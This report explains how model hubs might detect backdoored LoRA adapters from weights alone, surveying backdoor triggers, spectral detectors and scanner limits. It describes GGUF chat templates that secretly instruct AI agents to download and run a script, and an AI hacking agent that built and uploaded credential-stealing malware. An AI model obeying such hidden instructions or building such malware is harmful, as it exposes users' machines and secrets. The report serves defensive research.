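# What malware detection teaches about scanning uploaded model weights for tampering

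## Background: fine-tuned weights, backdoors and three ways to detect them

A model hub, such as Hugging Face Hub, is a website where people publish trained AI models for others to download. Anyone can open an account and upload, and many uploads are modified versions of a few widely used models.

In an ordinary case, an account with no history uploads an adapter, a small file of numbers that changes how a particular language model answers when a user loads the two together. The description says that the adapter improves answers about bookkeeping. The hub has to decide whether to list it. The hub has the file and can obtain the language model it was made for, but does not have the training data. If the adapter hides some unwanted behaviour, nobody at the hub knows what input would trigger it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues,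 2026) starts from this situation and argues that running every adapter on test inputs is too slow when there are thousands to screen.

So the question is whether the numbers alone can show that somebody has tampered with the model. Tampering here means a deliberate, undisclosed change to a model's weights that alters its behaviour. Antivirus companies have long faced a similar question about programs from strangers, and their record offers something to judge the answer by. (Hubs also scan for malicious code packed inside model files. That is a separate problem, since a file can hold nothing but numbers and still make a model misbehave.)

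### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Training searches for weights that bring the network's outputs close to the desired ones. A large language model has billions of weights.

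A base model is a model trained on a very large body of text, usually to predict the next token (a word or part of one). This training is expensive, so most people start with someone else's base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. If W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference ΔW = W − W₀ is the change made by fine-tuning.

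Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and ΔW has as many entries as the matrix itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that trains fewer parameters and that most adapters now use. It freezes W₀ and writes the change as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank and is small.

Suppose W₀ is four by four, and r = 1. Then B is a single column and A a single row:

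```
     1                               0  3  4  0
B =  2     A = 0  3  4  0     BA =   0  6  8  0
     2                               0  6  8  0
     0                               0  0  0  0
```

This example stores eight numbers to change a matrix of sixteen, a small saving that becomes large in real models. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, and a LoRA change of rank 4 to that matrix needs 98,304 numbers. With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

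However, this restricts the form ΔW can take. Every row of BA above is a multiple of the same row, (0, 3, 4, 0), so the change responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction. An input of length 1 along that pattern, (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), produces the output (5, 10, 10, 0), which has length 15. Any input at right angles to the pattern produces zero. The 15 is a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix acts along one of its separate directions.

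If we raise the rank to 2 and the extra column and row put a 2 in the bottom left corner, the matrix also responds to a second pattern, unrelated to the first, with strength 2. Its singular values are then 15 and 2. Any matrix ΔW can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input patterns at right angles to one another, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of Σ lists the strengths. A LoRA change of rank r has at most r singular values above zero. Two matrices can have the same singular values but quite different entries, because singular values measure only the strengths of the directions.

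A real adapter contains many such changes. The adapters in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) have rank 8 and alter two matrices in each of a model's 28 layers. Each adapter therefore has 56 weight differences and at most 448 non-zero singular values, which summarize a file with far more entries. A weight scanner, a detector that judges a model from its weights without running it, typically computes its features from such summaries.

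### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or other pattern. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model that answers questions about capital cities has learned to ignore wrong suggestions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model still answers Lima. But when the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, the backdoored model agrees that it is Quito. Security researchers call this triggered behaviour the payload.

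Khilar describes such models with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 0.88 in these experiments. A tester who never types the trigger phrase sees a normal model, and is unlikely to guess it. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token sequences.

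Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data does not guarantee that a backdoor is removed. Before today's chatbots, Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US street signs that labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25 percent on average. For language models, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports attacks in which a backdoor persists after users fine-tune the model or give it further safety training.

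Some tampering doesn't need a secret trigger phrase. For example, some of Paul's adapters make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. Tampering can also be done without training. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, cites PoisonGPT, a model whose makers edited its parameters directly to make it spread misinformation and then uploaded it to Hugging Face.

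### Three training methods

A hub receives the finished weights and has only the uploader's word for how they were made. The training method is the procedure that produced the weight difference. Three training methods are relevant to the evidence on weight scanners.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should produce, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. It is usually the first stage after a base model's initial training.

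*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without first training a separate model to score answers.

Activation steering changes a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love". Adding the difference to the model's activations while it was writing made its text more positive.

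SFT and DPO both change the weights through many small corrections, each computed from examples. Steering skips this process and, in its original form, doesn't change the weights at all, so it would leave no trace in an uploaded file. Paul, however, converted steering directions into LoRA matrices, producing adapters with the same shape as the SFT and DPO adapters by a very different procedure. These steering-based adapters are a useful test for a scanner, which must work on whatever method an uploader chose.

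### Static inspection, dynamic analysis and anomaly detection

Static inspection means examining a program's file without running it. A tool might break the code into instructions, or search it for a signature, which is a fixed pattern, such as a string of bytes, that identifies known malware. Dynamic analysis means running the program, normally on an isolated or simulated machine, and judging it by what it does. Anomaly detection means establishing what normal files or activity look like and flagging whatever differs, so it needs no examples of malware.

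All of these have counterparts for models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, distinguishes weight analysis from trigger inversion. Weight analysis is a form of static inspection, since it looks for statistical irregularities in the parameters without giving the model any inputs. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor, is dynamic, as is any test that prompts the model and examines its answers or activations.

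Anomaly detection can be static or dynamic, because the term describes what a detector learns from, not whether it runs the model. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is static and learns from 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, all labelled, for each base model. Khilar's detector is also static, but it compares a suspect model with a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base model and uses no poisoned examples.

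That comparison is essential because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar measured how strongly two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model acted on each token in the vocabulary, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. A large score therefore meant little until Khilar knew what score was normal for that token.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each file a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the operator picks. The false positive rate is the share of clean files that the detector flags. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it does not depend on the threshold.

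Suppose two tampered adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The tampered adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one tampered and one clean adapter, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches one of the two tampered adapters and flags one of the three clean ones, a false positive rate of 33 percent.

For a hub, the false positive rate may matter more than the AUC. If 10 of 10,000 uploads are tampered with and the false positive rate is 1 percent, the hub gets about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. Small tests can't measure rates that low precisely. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector on 50 clean adapters for each base model. Even zero false alarms in 50 would be statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent.

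Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector has picked up a real difference but ranks the examples in reverse. Paul reports the extreme case, in which a classifier trained to recognise harmful adapters made with DPO had an AUC of 0.00 on adapters derived from steering, because it rated every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter.

Inverting the scores would give a perfect detector, but only for someone who already knew which files came from steering, and uploaders don't have to disclose that. The same caution applies to the "orientation-free" AUC that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use for single features, which is the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC. It measures how much information a feature carries, but doesn't show that one fixed rule would work on the next model.

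### Programs and weight matrices

An obvious weakness of the comparison with malware is that an analyst can read a program's instructions one by one but can't interpret individual weights this way. If an instruction deletes the user's files, the analyst can point to it, copy the surrounding bytes and look for the same bytes elsewhere. The entry 8 in the matrix BA above contributes to the response to every input with a nonzero third component, and its effect depends on the other entries and on every later layer, so it has no particular function of its own.

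Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who could redesign the network might add a separate part to detect a backdoor's trigger, but the user normally sets the design, so the attacker has to build the behaviour into the existing weights. Training the same backdoor again from a different random start gives different weights, so there is no fixed string of bytes to use as a signature. Even a successful scan may not locate the weights that make the backdoor work. Khilar's method identifies a word of the trigger phrase from the weights alone, yet when Khilar restored every weight the method had read to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time.

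OWASP goes too far when it calls models "binary black boxes" for which static inspection offers little assurance, because Khilar and others have since found backdoors by examining weights, at least in small models. The claim also makes software sound easier to inspect than it is. NIST's *Vetting the Security of Mobile Apps*, a guide for organisations that must approve or reject apps, describes fully understanding what software does as "one of the classic impossible problems of computer science" and warns against relying on any single tool. Antivirus products have also had to rely on partial signs of malice. But many of those signs depend on a program having parts that a tool can isolate and compare. A weight matrix has no such parts, so each lesson from malware detection must be tested separately against the evidence on models.

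## What model hubs scan for today

Hugging Face runs antivirus software on everything people upload to look for malicious code. Each upload is a repository, a folder that usually holds the weights, settings, a description and sometimes Python scripts, so it has several places for code besides the weights.

Any check on these files has to be fast. Hugging Face held more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Cisco, which supplies one of the hub's scanners, reported that when the total was nearly 1.9 million, a new model arrived every seven seconds on average, or about 12,000 a day.

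### Pickle files

Python programmers often save data with pickle, a built-in tool that turns objects in memory into a file and back. Pickle became the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a program carries out in order when it loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older documentation page, explains which instructions are dangerous. Some import a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. In a normal file, these instructions rebuild the matrices of weights, but they can also call a function that executes any Python code. That code runs when a user loads the file, before the model produces any output.

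A scanner can easily read a pickle file's instructions without running them. Hugging Face's pickle scanner extracts the name of every function that a file would import, lists the names next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. This is a direct form of static inspection, because a pickle file has to name what it imports.

Even so, the scanner makes mistakes. It depends on lists of safe and unsafe imports, which Hugging Face maintains on a "best-effort" basis, and the company warns that the check is not foolproof. Trail of Bits, a security firm with a rival tool, reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the hub and the scanners failed to detect it. This single case shows that a file can pass the scan and still be malicious, though not how often that happens.

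### Safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face designed another format, safetensors, to remove this risk. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file in this format has a header that describes its contents, followed by the raw numbers. Nothing in the file is executable, so loading it can't run code. Hugging Face and two other AI organisations commissioned an outside audit of the format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file execute code. The format only makes loading safe, and an adapter stored in it can still contain a backdoor.

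People who run language models on their own computers often use a third format, GGUF, which packs everything into a single file. According to the format's specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, the file starts with a header and a list of named settings called metadata. A table then records the name, size and position of each matrix, and the weights follow. A GGUF file can hold a whole model or only a LoRA adapter.

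The metadata matters for security because it can include a small program. This program, the chat template, turns a conversation into the single piece of text that a language model continues, with markers that show who is speaking. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a guide from a developer of software for local models, explains that templates use Jinja, a language with loops, conditions and variables. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and the software around the model runs it every time someone adds a message.

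The template therefore controls the exact text that the model receives. If it inserts an extra sentence, the model processes that sentence as part of the conversation, but the user doesn't see it in the chat window. Models in the safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file in the repository.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time its owner saves a change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a visitor sees a badge that marks a file as ok or infected. A missing badge can mean the file is still waiting to be scanned or the scan failed. If the scanner finds any unsafe file, a warning appears, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

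These scans use ClamAV, a free antivirus engine that Cisco maintains. For years it could recognise ordinary malware but not malicious pickle files, which is why Hugging Face wrote the separate check on imports. Cisco has since extended ClamAV to detect malicious code in common model formats, and says the check takes milliseconds.

Several outside companies add their own verdicts. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, looks for exploits in pickle files and in files for Keras, another machine learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes analysing the code inside model files for paths that could lead to harm. VirusTotal, a service that collects the results of many antivirus engines, joined in October 2025 and announced that its results would appear on the hub's file pages, with a link to the full report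 (VirusTotal, 2025).

JFrog, a software security company, focuses on reducing false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code inside a model file is often harmless, so the scanner first finds the code and then analyses what it would do. JFrog claims that this eliminates 96 percent of the false positives from the hub's other scanners. That figure is a vendor's assessment of its competitors, but false positives are a real problem because legitimate pickle files also import and call functions.

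A user can therefore see conflicting verdicts on the same page. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa. Its list of formats that JFrog searches for malicious code includes GGUF but not safetensors, which makes sense because safetensors files can't contain any.

### The Malspark scan

In late November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for one kind of attack, as part of the open-source security project Malspark (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Of these repositories, 226,310 held GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Düzgün found five malicious models, all in GGUF format and still online, with 2,428 downloads in total.

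Two of the files came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's Windows computer. The trojan was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models never reads, so it could do nothing by itself. On 26 November, however, the account changed both files' chat templates so that the models would prompt users to run a command that started the trojan.

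The other three models came from a second account and contained no trojan. Their templates targeted AI agents, models that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. When the user's message included a certain phrase, the template gave the agent a hidden instruction to download and run a script.

That behaviour fits the definition of a backdoor, with a trigger and a payload, but the weights did not cause it. The template contained the trigger phrase and the instruction as text, so anyone who opened it could read both. In all five files, the harmful content was outside the numbers that the software loads as weights.

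The title of Düzgün's report refers to "victims", which overstates what the scan established because, as Düzgün acknowledges, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) breaks the total down by model, and Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the trojan without the template that would have led them to start it. After that date, a user still had to run the command. The number of computers the attackers reached is unknown.

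Düzgün also has a product to promote, a free tool called gguf-radar that finds suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files without running them. But others can check the central claims. Cornelißen queried Hugging Face's database on 29 November and found that the company had disabled all five repositories (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026).

Cornelißen also found a copy of one model on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Ollama publishes a hash of each file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. The copy's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report, so the copy could be identified without downloading it. An exact copy of a known bad file is the easiest case for any scanner, but this one was still available after the original had been removed from another hub.

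The scan found five cases in 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. At that rate, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. The true number may be higher, because the scan could find only what the tool was built to detect. The result also can't be used to estimate how many models have tampered weights.

### An AI agent that published malware

JFrog's researchers reported a different campaign the same week, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes their findings in detail. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The repository contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys, but no working model.

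Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had produced it and sent that machine's secrets to the hub, including a database password and an API key that gives paid access to an AI model. From the leak, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had written, uploaded and tested the malware. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

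Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The malicious code was in Python scripts, which a repository can include for models with an unusual design. These scripts run only if the user gives permission when loading the model. A user who gives permission is trusting the uploader's code, whatever format the weights are in.

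Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim. But an agent that can publish, test and revise malicious repositories within hours makes it easier for an attacker to keep trying until one passes the scanners.

### Clean files with tampered weights

Both November campaigns delivered harmful instructions that a program or agent would follow, and a scanner can in principle find such instructions by reading the files. A backdoor in the weights contains no such instructions. Suppose the bookkeeping adapter from the start of this report has a backdoor, and the uploader saves the adapter as a safetensors file with no scripts or chat template. ClamAV would find no malware, the pickle scanner would have no imports to list, the tools from JFrog and Protect AI would find no code, and VirusTotal's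 engines would have nothing to flag.

Those verdicts would all be correct, because the file can't harm the computer that opens it. But a visitor who sees an "ok" badge may take it as a judgement on the model, though the scanners checked only the file. Hugging Face's guide to its security features covers malware, pickle files and leaked passwords and keys, along with the two outside scanners. It lists no check of whether the weights produce behaviour the uploader has not disclosed.

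In its announcement, VirusTotal lists hidden backdoors among the threats to AI models, and Cisco mentions backdoored model files, but the model-specific tools they describe look for dangerous code and unsafe loading. Hugging Face also lets uploaders sign their changes cryptographically. A signature can confirm who published a file, but Hugging Face notes that it doesn't show the file is safe.

Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, has the same limit. It detects hidden data in a GGUF file and can rebuild the file without that data, leaving the weights unchanged. That is the right design for removing a trojan, but it would also preserve a backdoor in the weights. A text search would not help either. The malicious templates contained their trigger phrase in readable form, but no file in the repository of Khilar's backdoored model would need to contain the words "Quartz ledger:".

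## How a weight scanner works

The hub's existing scanners pass the bookkeeping adapter because they look for code, and the file contains only numbers. A weight scanner analyzes those numbers. It obtains the weight difference ΔW, reduces it to features, compares them with those of known models, and flags the upload if the score is above a threshold. Published scanners differ mostly in how much of ΔW they keep and which known models they need for the comparison.

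### Obtaining the weight difference

An adapter file stores the change that fine-tuning made as the two thin matrices B and A, so the scanner only has to multiply them. For a fully fine-tuned model, the scanner subtracts the base model's weights from the uploaded ones. If it uses the wrong base model, the result also includes every difference between that model and the right one.

The size of the weight change is not a reliable sign of tampering on its own. Fine-tuning always moves the weights, as *SilentCall* (2026) points out in a study of backdoors in AI agents, and a long harmless fine-tune may move them further than a short malicious one. The study therefore compares each poisoned model with a clean model trained with the same recipe on the same data, minus the poisoned half. At both model sizes, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model's. A hub can't repeat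 this comparison for a stranger's upload because it has neither the data nor the recipe, so it needs features that distinguish tampered adapters from clean ones in general.

Many scanners compute these features from singular values, the strengths of ΔW's separate directions. Finding them in a matrix with millions of entries is slow, but adapters allow a shortcut, which Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, set out. Any thin matrix B equals a product Q₁R₁, where the columns of Q₁ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R₁ is a small square matrix. In the same way, A turned on its side equals Q₂R₂. Therefore

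```
BA = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ
```

The outer matrices change the directions but not the strengths, so BA has the same nonzero singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ. For an adapter of rank 16, R₁R₂ᵀ is only 16 by 16. In the rank-1 example from the background section, R₁ and R₂ are the lengths of the column B and the row A, 3 and 5, and their product is the singular value 15.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describes each adapter with 20 numbers, five statistics for the change it makes to each of four weight matrices. These matrices, called projections, belong to the attention in layer 21 of the model, the mechanism that lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. The query and key projections determine how much each earlier token counts, the value projection determines what information it contributes, and the output projection passes the combined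 result on to the rest of the model.

The leading singular value, σ₁, and the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), measure how large the change is. Energy concentration, E, and spectral entropy, H, describe how the change is distributed over its directions:

```
S = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ
E = σ₁ / S
H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ),  where pᵢ = σᵢ / S
```

E is the share of the total that belongs to the strongest direction. H is high when many directions have similar strengths and low when a few dominate. Take two invented sets of singular values that both add up to 16, and use logarithms to base 2:

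```
Concentrated: 12, 2, 1, 1
E = 12/16 = 0.75
H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.0625 × 4 + 0.0625 × 4 = 1.19

Spread out: 4, 4, 4, 4
E = 4/16 = 0.25
H = 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2
```

The entropy of four singular values can't exceed 2, so the second set is as spread out as possible. Multiplying every value in a set by ten would also multiply σ₁ and the Frobenius norm by ten, but E and H would stay the same.

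The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is calculated from the individual entries of the matrix rather than its singular values. It is the average fourth power of an entry's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a few entries are extreme. For example, kurtosis is about 14 for a matrix with fifteen zeros and a single 1, and 1 for a matrix in which half the entries are 1 and half are −1.

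The choice of these statistics is based on a hypothesis about backdoors. A backdoor is a simple rule that connects a trigger to a response, so it should add one strong direction to ΔW, while an ordinary task needs many moderate adjustments. This is plausible but can't hold in every case. A harmless adapter that ends every answer with the same sentence has also learned a simple rule, so its spectrum might be concentrated too.

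In some adapters, the strong direction also reveals the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied backdoors that made the model write "HACKED". They took the strongest output direction in the change to a Llama model's output projection and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. The first token related to "HACK" ranked about fifth on average when 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, but such tokens were usually missing from the list when only 1 percent did.

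### From features to a verdict

A σ₁ of 8 may be high for adapters of one base model and normal for another. The detector therefore converts each of the 20 numbers to a standard score, z, which is its distance from the average of reference adapters in standard deviations. Logistic regression then combines the scores:

```
P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b))
```

P lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the adapter more closely resembles the poisoned examples. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the labelled clean and poisoned adapters. These are only 21 numbers in total, so the classifier is very simple.

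The threshold also comes from the labelled examples. If every poisoned adapter scores higher than every clean one, the rule puts the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.3. If the two groups overlap, the rule picks the threshold that maximises the share of poisoned adapters caught minus the share of clean adapters flagged. This treats the two shares as equally important, which would work poorly for a hub because nearly all its uploads are clean.

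Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector separately for three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones. The clean adapters came from ordinary training data, such as instructions, school maths problems and programming tasks. On all three base models, the detector perfectly separated the clean test adapters from the poisoned ones.

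An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97 percent accuracy on a Llama model. That detector added the four weight differences together before computing the five statistics, so it had 5 numbers per adapter instead of 20. It missed two of 50 poisoned adapters and flagged one of 50 clean ones. Adding matrices can hide a pattern, since a change in one projection may cancel a change in another. Keeping them separate also helped because the most informative statistic and projection differed from one base model to the next. (The earlier version also works through a sample adapter whose figures can't all describe one matrix, since its Frobenius norm exceeds the sum of its singular values. That example is best treated as an illustration.)

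The perfect separation is a strong result, but the test was easy. The poisoned adapters had only two types of trigger, a rare token such as "cf" and a phrase such as "Important update:", and both types were in the calibration data. The test therefore shows that the detector recognises more backdoors of the kinds it was calibrated on. When Pitzalis and colleagues tried the five-number version on attacks that weren't in its training data, its average AUC was close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector.

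The choice of layer may have made the test easier too. According to the earlier version, all the adapters targeted layer 21, the layer the detector reads. The team also compared adapters at other layers, using a combined score from 0 to 1 for how well the poisoned adapters separated from the clean ones. The score was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.07 at layer 9. Many real adapters change every layer, as Paul's do, and a hub's operators don't know in advance which layers matter for a backdoor.

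The false positive rate is uncertain even for familiar backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on a combined 150 clean adapters across the three base models, but its true rate could still be about 2 percent, which would mean 240 false alarms a day at Hugging Face's rate of uploads.

The hub would also need 500 labelled adapters for each base model it wanted to cover. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters and found that the base model affected the statistics more than a backdoor did. Poisoning shifted the features consistently within each model family, but the poisoned adapters from all three families didn't cluster in a shared region. A threshold for Llama therefore can't simply be reused for Gemma.

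### Feeding the whole matrix to a neural network

Twenty numbers leave out almost all the information in an adapter. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a neural network the weight differences themselves. The detector computes BA for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the results. The sizes of B and A depend on the adapter's rank, but BA always has the same shape, so the network can accept adapters of any rank. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter.

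The network begins with a convolutional layer, which slides small grids of learned weights across the matrices and produces a much smaller output. Further layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. Training determines which patterns the network uses, so nobody has to decide beforehand that singular values or extreme entries are important. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with simple averaging, accuracy fell from 98 to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Replacing it with the largest value in each region gave 89 percent. The useful information seems to lie in local details that averaging erases.

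Such a network needs many labelled examples, so Sun and colleagues built a public collection called PADBench. It contains 13,300 adapters, 5,900 clean and 7,400 with a backdoor. Most are for language models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, but 1,000 are for an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures. The collection includes ordinary LoRA adapters and four LoRA variants, with ranks from 8 to 2,048.

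PADBench has a wider range of triggers than the two types above. Some adapters respond to a rare word or a fixed sentence, others to a particular sentence structure or to text in a biblical style. A style has no fixed wording that a text filter could search for. The payloads also vary. In some adapters the trigger makes the model call any film review positive, and in others it makes the model produce toxic text.

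For each configuration, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four fifths of the adapters and tested it on the rest, usually 100. Accuracy was at least 98 percent for every attack, LoRA variant and base model tested. In one experiment, training on only 100 adapters gave 97 percent accuracy. On a task where four older detectors that run the model could also be used, the best of them reached 88 percent and PEFTGuard reached 99 percent. However, PEFTGuard had trained on the same kind of backdoor that it was tested on, and a hub can't count on having that advantage.

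One result suggests that PEFTGuard detects traces of the poisoned training data rather than the backdoor itself. It correctly classified every test adapter made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts its rank during training, even though the backdoored ones give the attacker's chosen response to only 11 percent of triggered inputs on average. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors on purpose, because even an occasional toxic answer is a risk. The traces are useful evidence of tampering, but another attacker's data could leave different ones.

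Keeping so much information takes a lot of memory and time. Pitzalis and colleagues found that each adapter's matrices occupy about 4 GiB (just over 4 billion bytes), and that holding 850 training adapters in memory at once would take 3.3 TiB. In one of their tests, PEFTGuard took 1.22 hours to scan the adapters, while the five-number detector took 40 seconds. PEFTGuard also requires a new classifier whenever a base model has matrices of a different size.

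Pitzalis and colleagues designed their own detector, Z-PEFT, as a compromise. An attention layer is divided into heads that work in parallel. For each head, Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics from the singular values of the weight difference. This comes to about 49,000 numbers per adapter for Llama-2-7B, and Z-PEFT scanned the same test adapters in about 14 minutes. It had an AUC of 0.9986 on the kinds of backdoor in its training data.

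Simpler features can work as well on familiar backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) summarised all 196 matrices that its adapters changed in a small Qwen model, and found that statistics about their size separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. If detectors that use 20 numbers and detectors that use a billion both get nearly perfect results, these tests can't show which design is better. Comparing the detectors on attacks they weren't trained on is more informative.

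### Naming a likely trigger

All the trained classifiers above learn from labelled examples of backdoored adapters and return a score. A hub that rejected the bookkeeping adapter because of its score couldn't tell the uploader what was wrong, or easily check whether the detector had made a mistake. Khilar's method needs no backdoored examples and returns a token that probably belongs to the trigger phrase.

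If fine-tuning taught a model to react to one token, the matrices that process that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method therefore goes through the whole vocabulary and measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token:

```
score(k) = average length of ΔW·x(k)
```

Here x(k) is the input that token k produces at a given layer, and the average is over the matrices that receive this input. The output length of 15 in the rank-1 example is such a score for a single matrix.

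The calculation requires x(k) for every token and layer. A token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, but each layer alters this list, so by layer 8 it may be quite different. Khilar runs the base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and records the input that reaches each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the hub can reuse the results for every later upload and never has to run the suspect model. In a test with 12 backdoored models, some with no changes in their first layers, this approach found the right word in all 12. Using the token's original list at every layer found it in 8.

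Khilar also defines ΔW slightly differently, subtracting a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect instead of the base model. This partly cancels the changes that both fine-tunes share.

Even so, the raw scores are nearly useless. The correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes means that about 60 percent of the variation in one model's scores also appears in the other's. Khilar's explanation is that fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same directions each time, so tokens along those directions always get high scores. A trigger token may score far higher than usual and still rank below them.

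The solution is to ask whether a token's score is high compared with its own normal score. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes, computes the scores for every pair of them, and finds each token's mean and standard deviation. The standardised score is

```
z(k) = (score(k) − mean(k)) / standard deviation(k)
```

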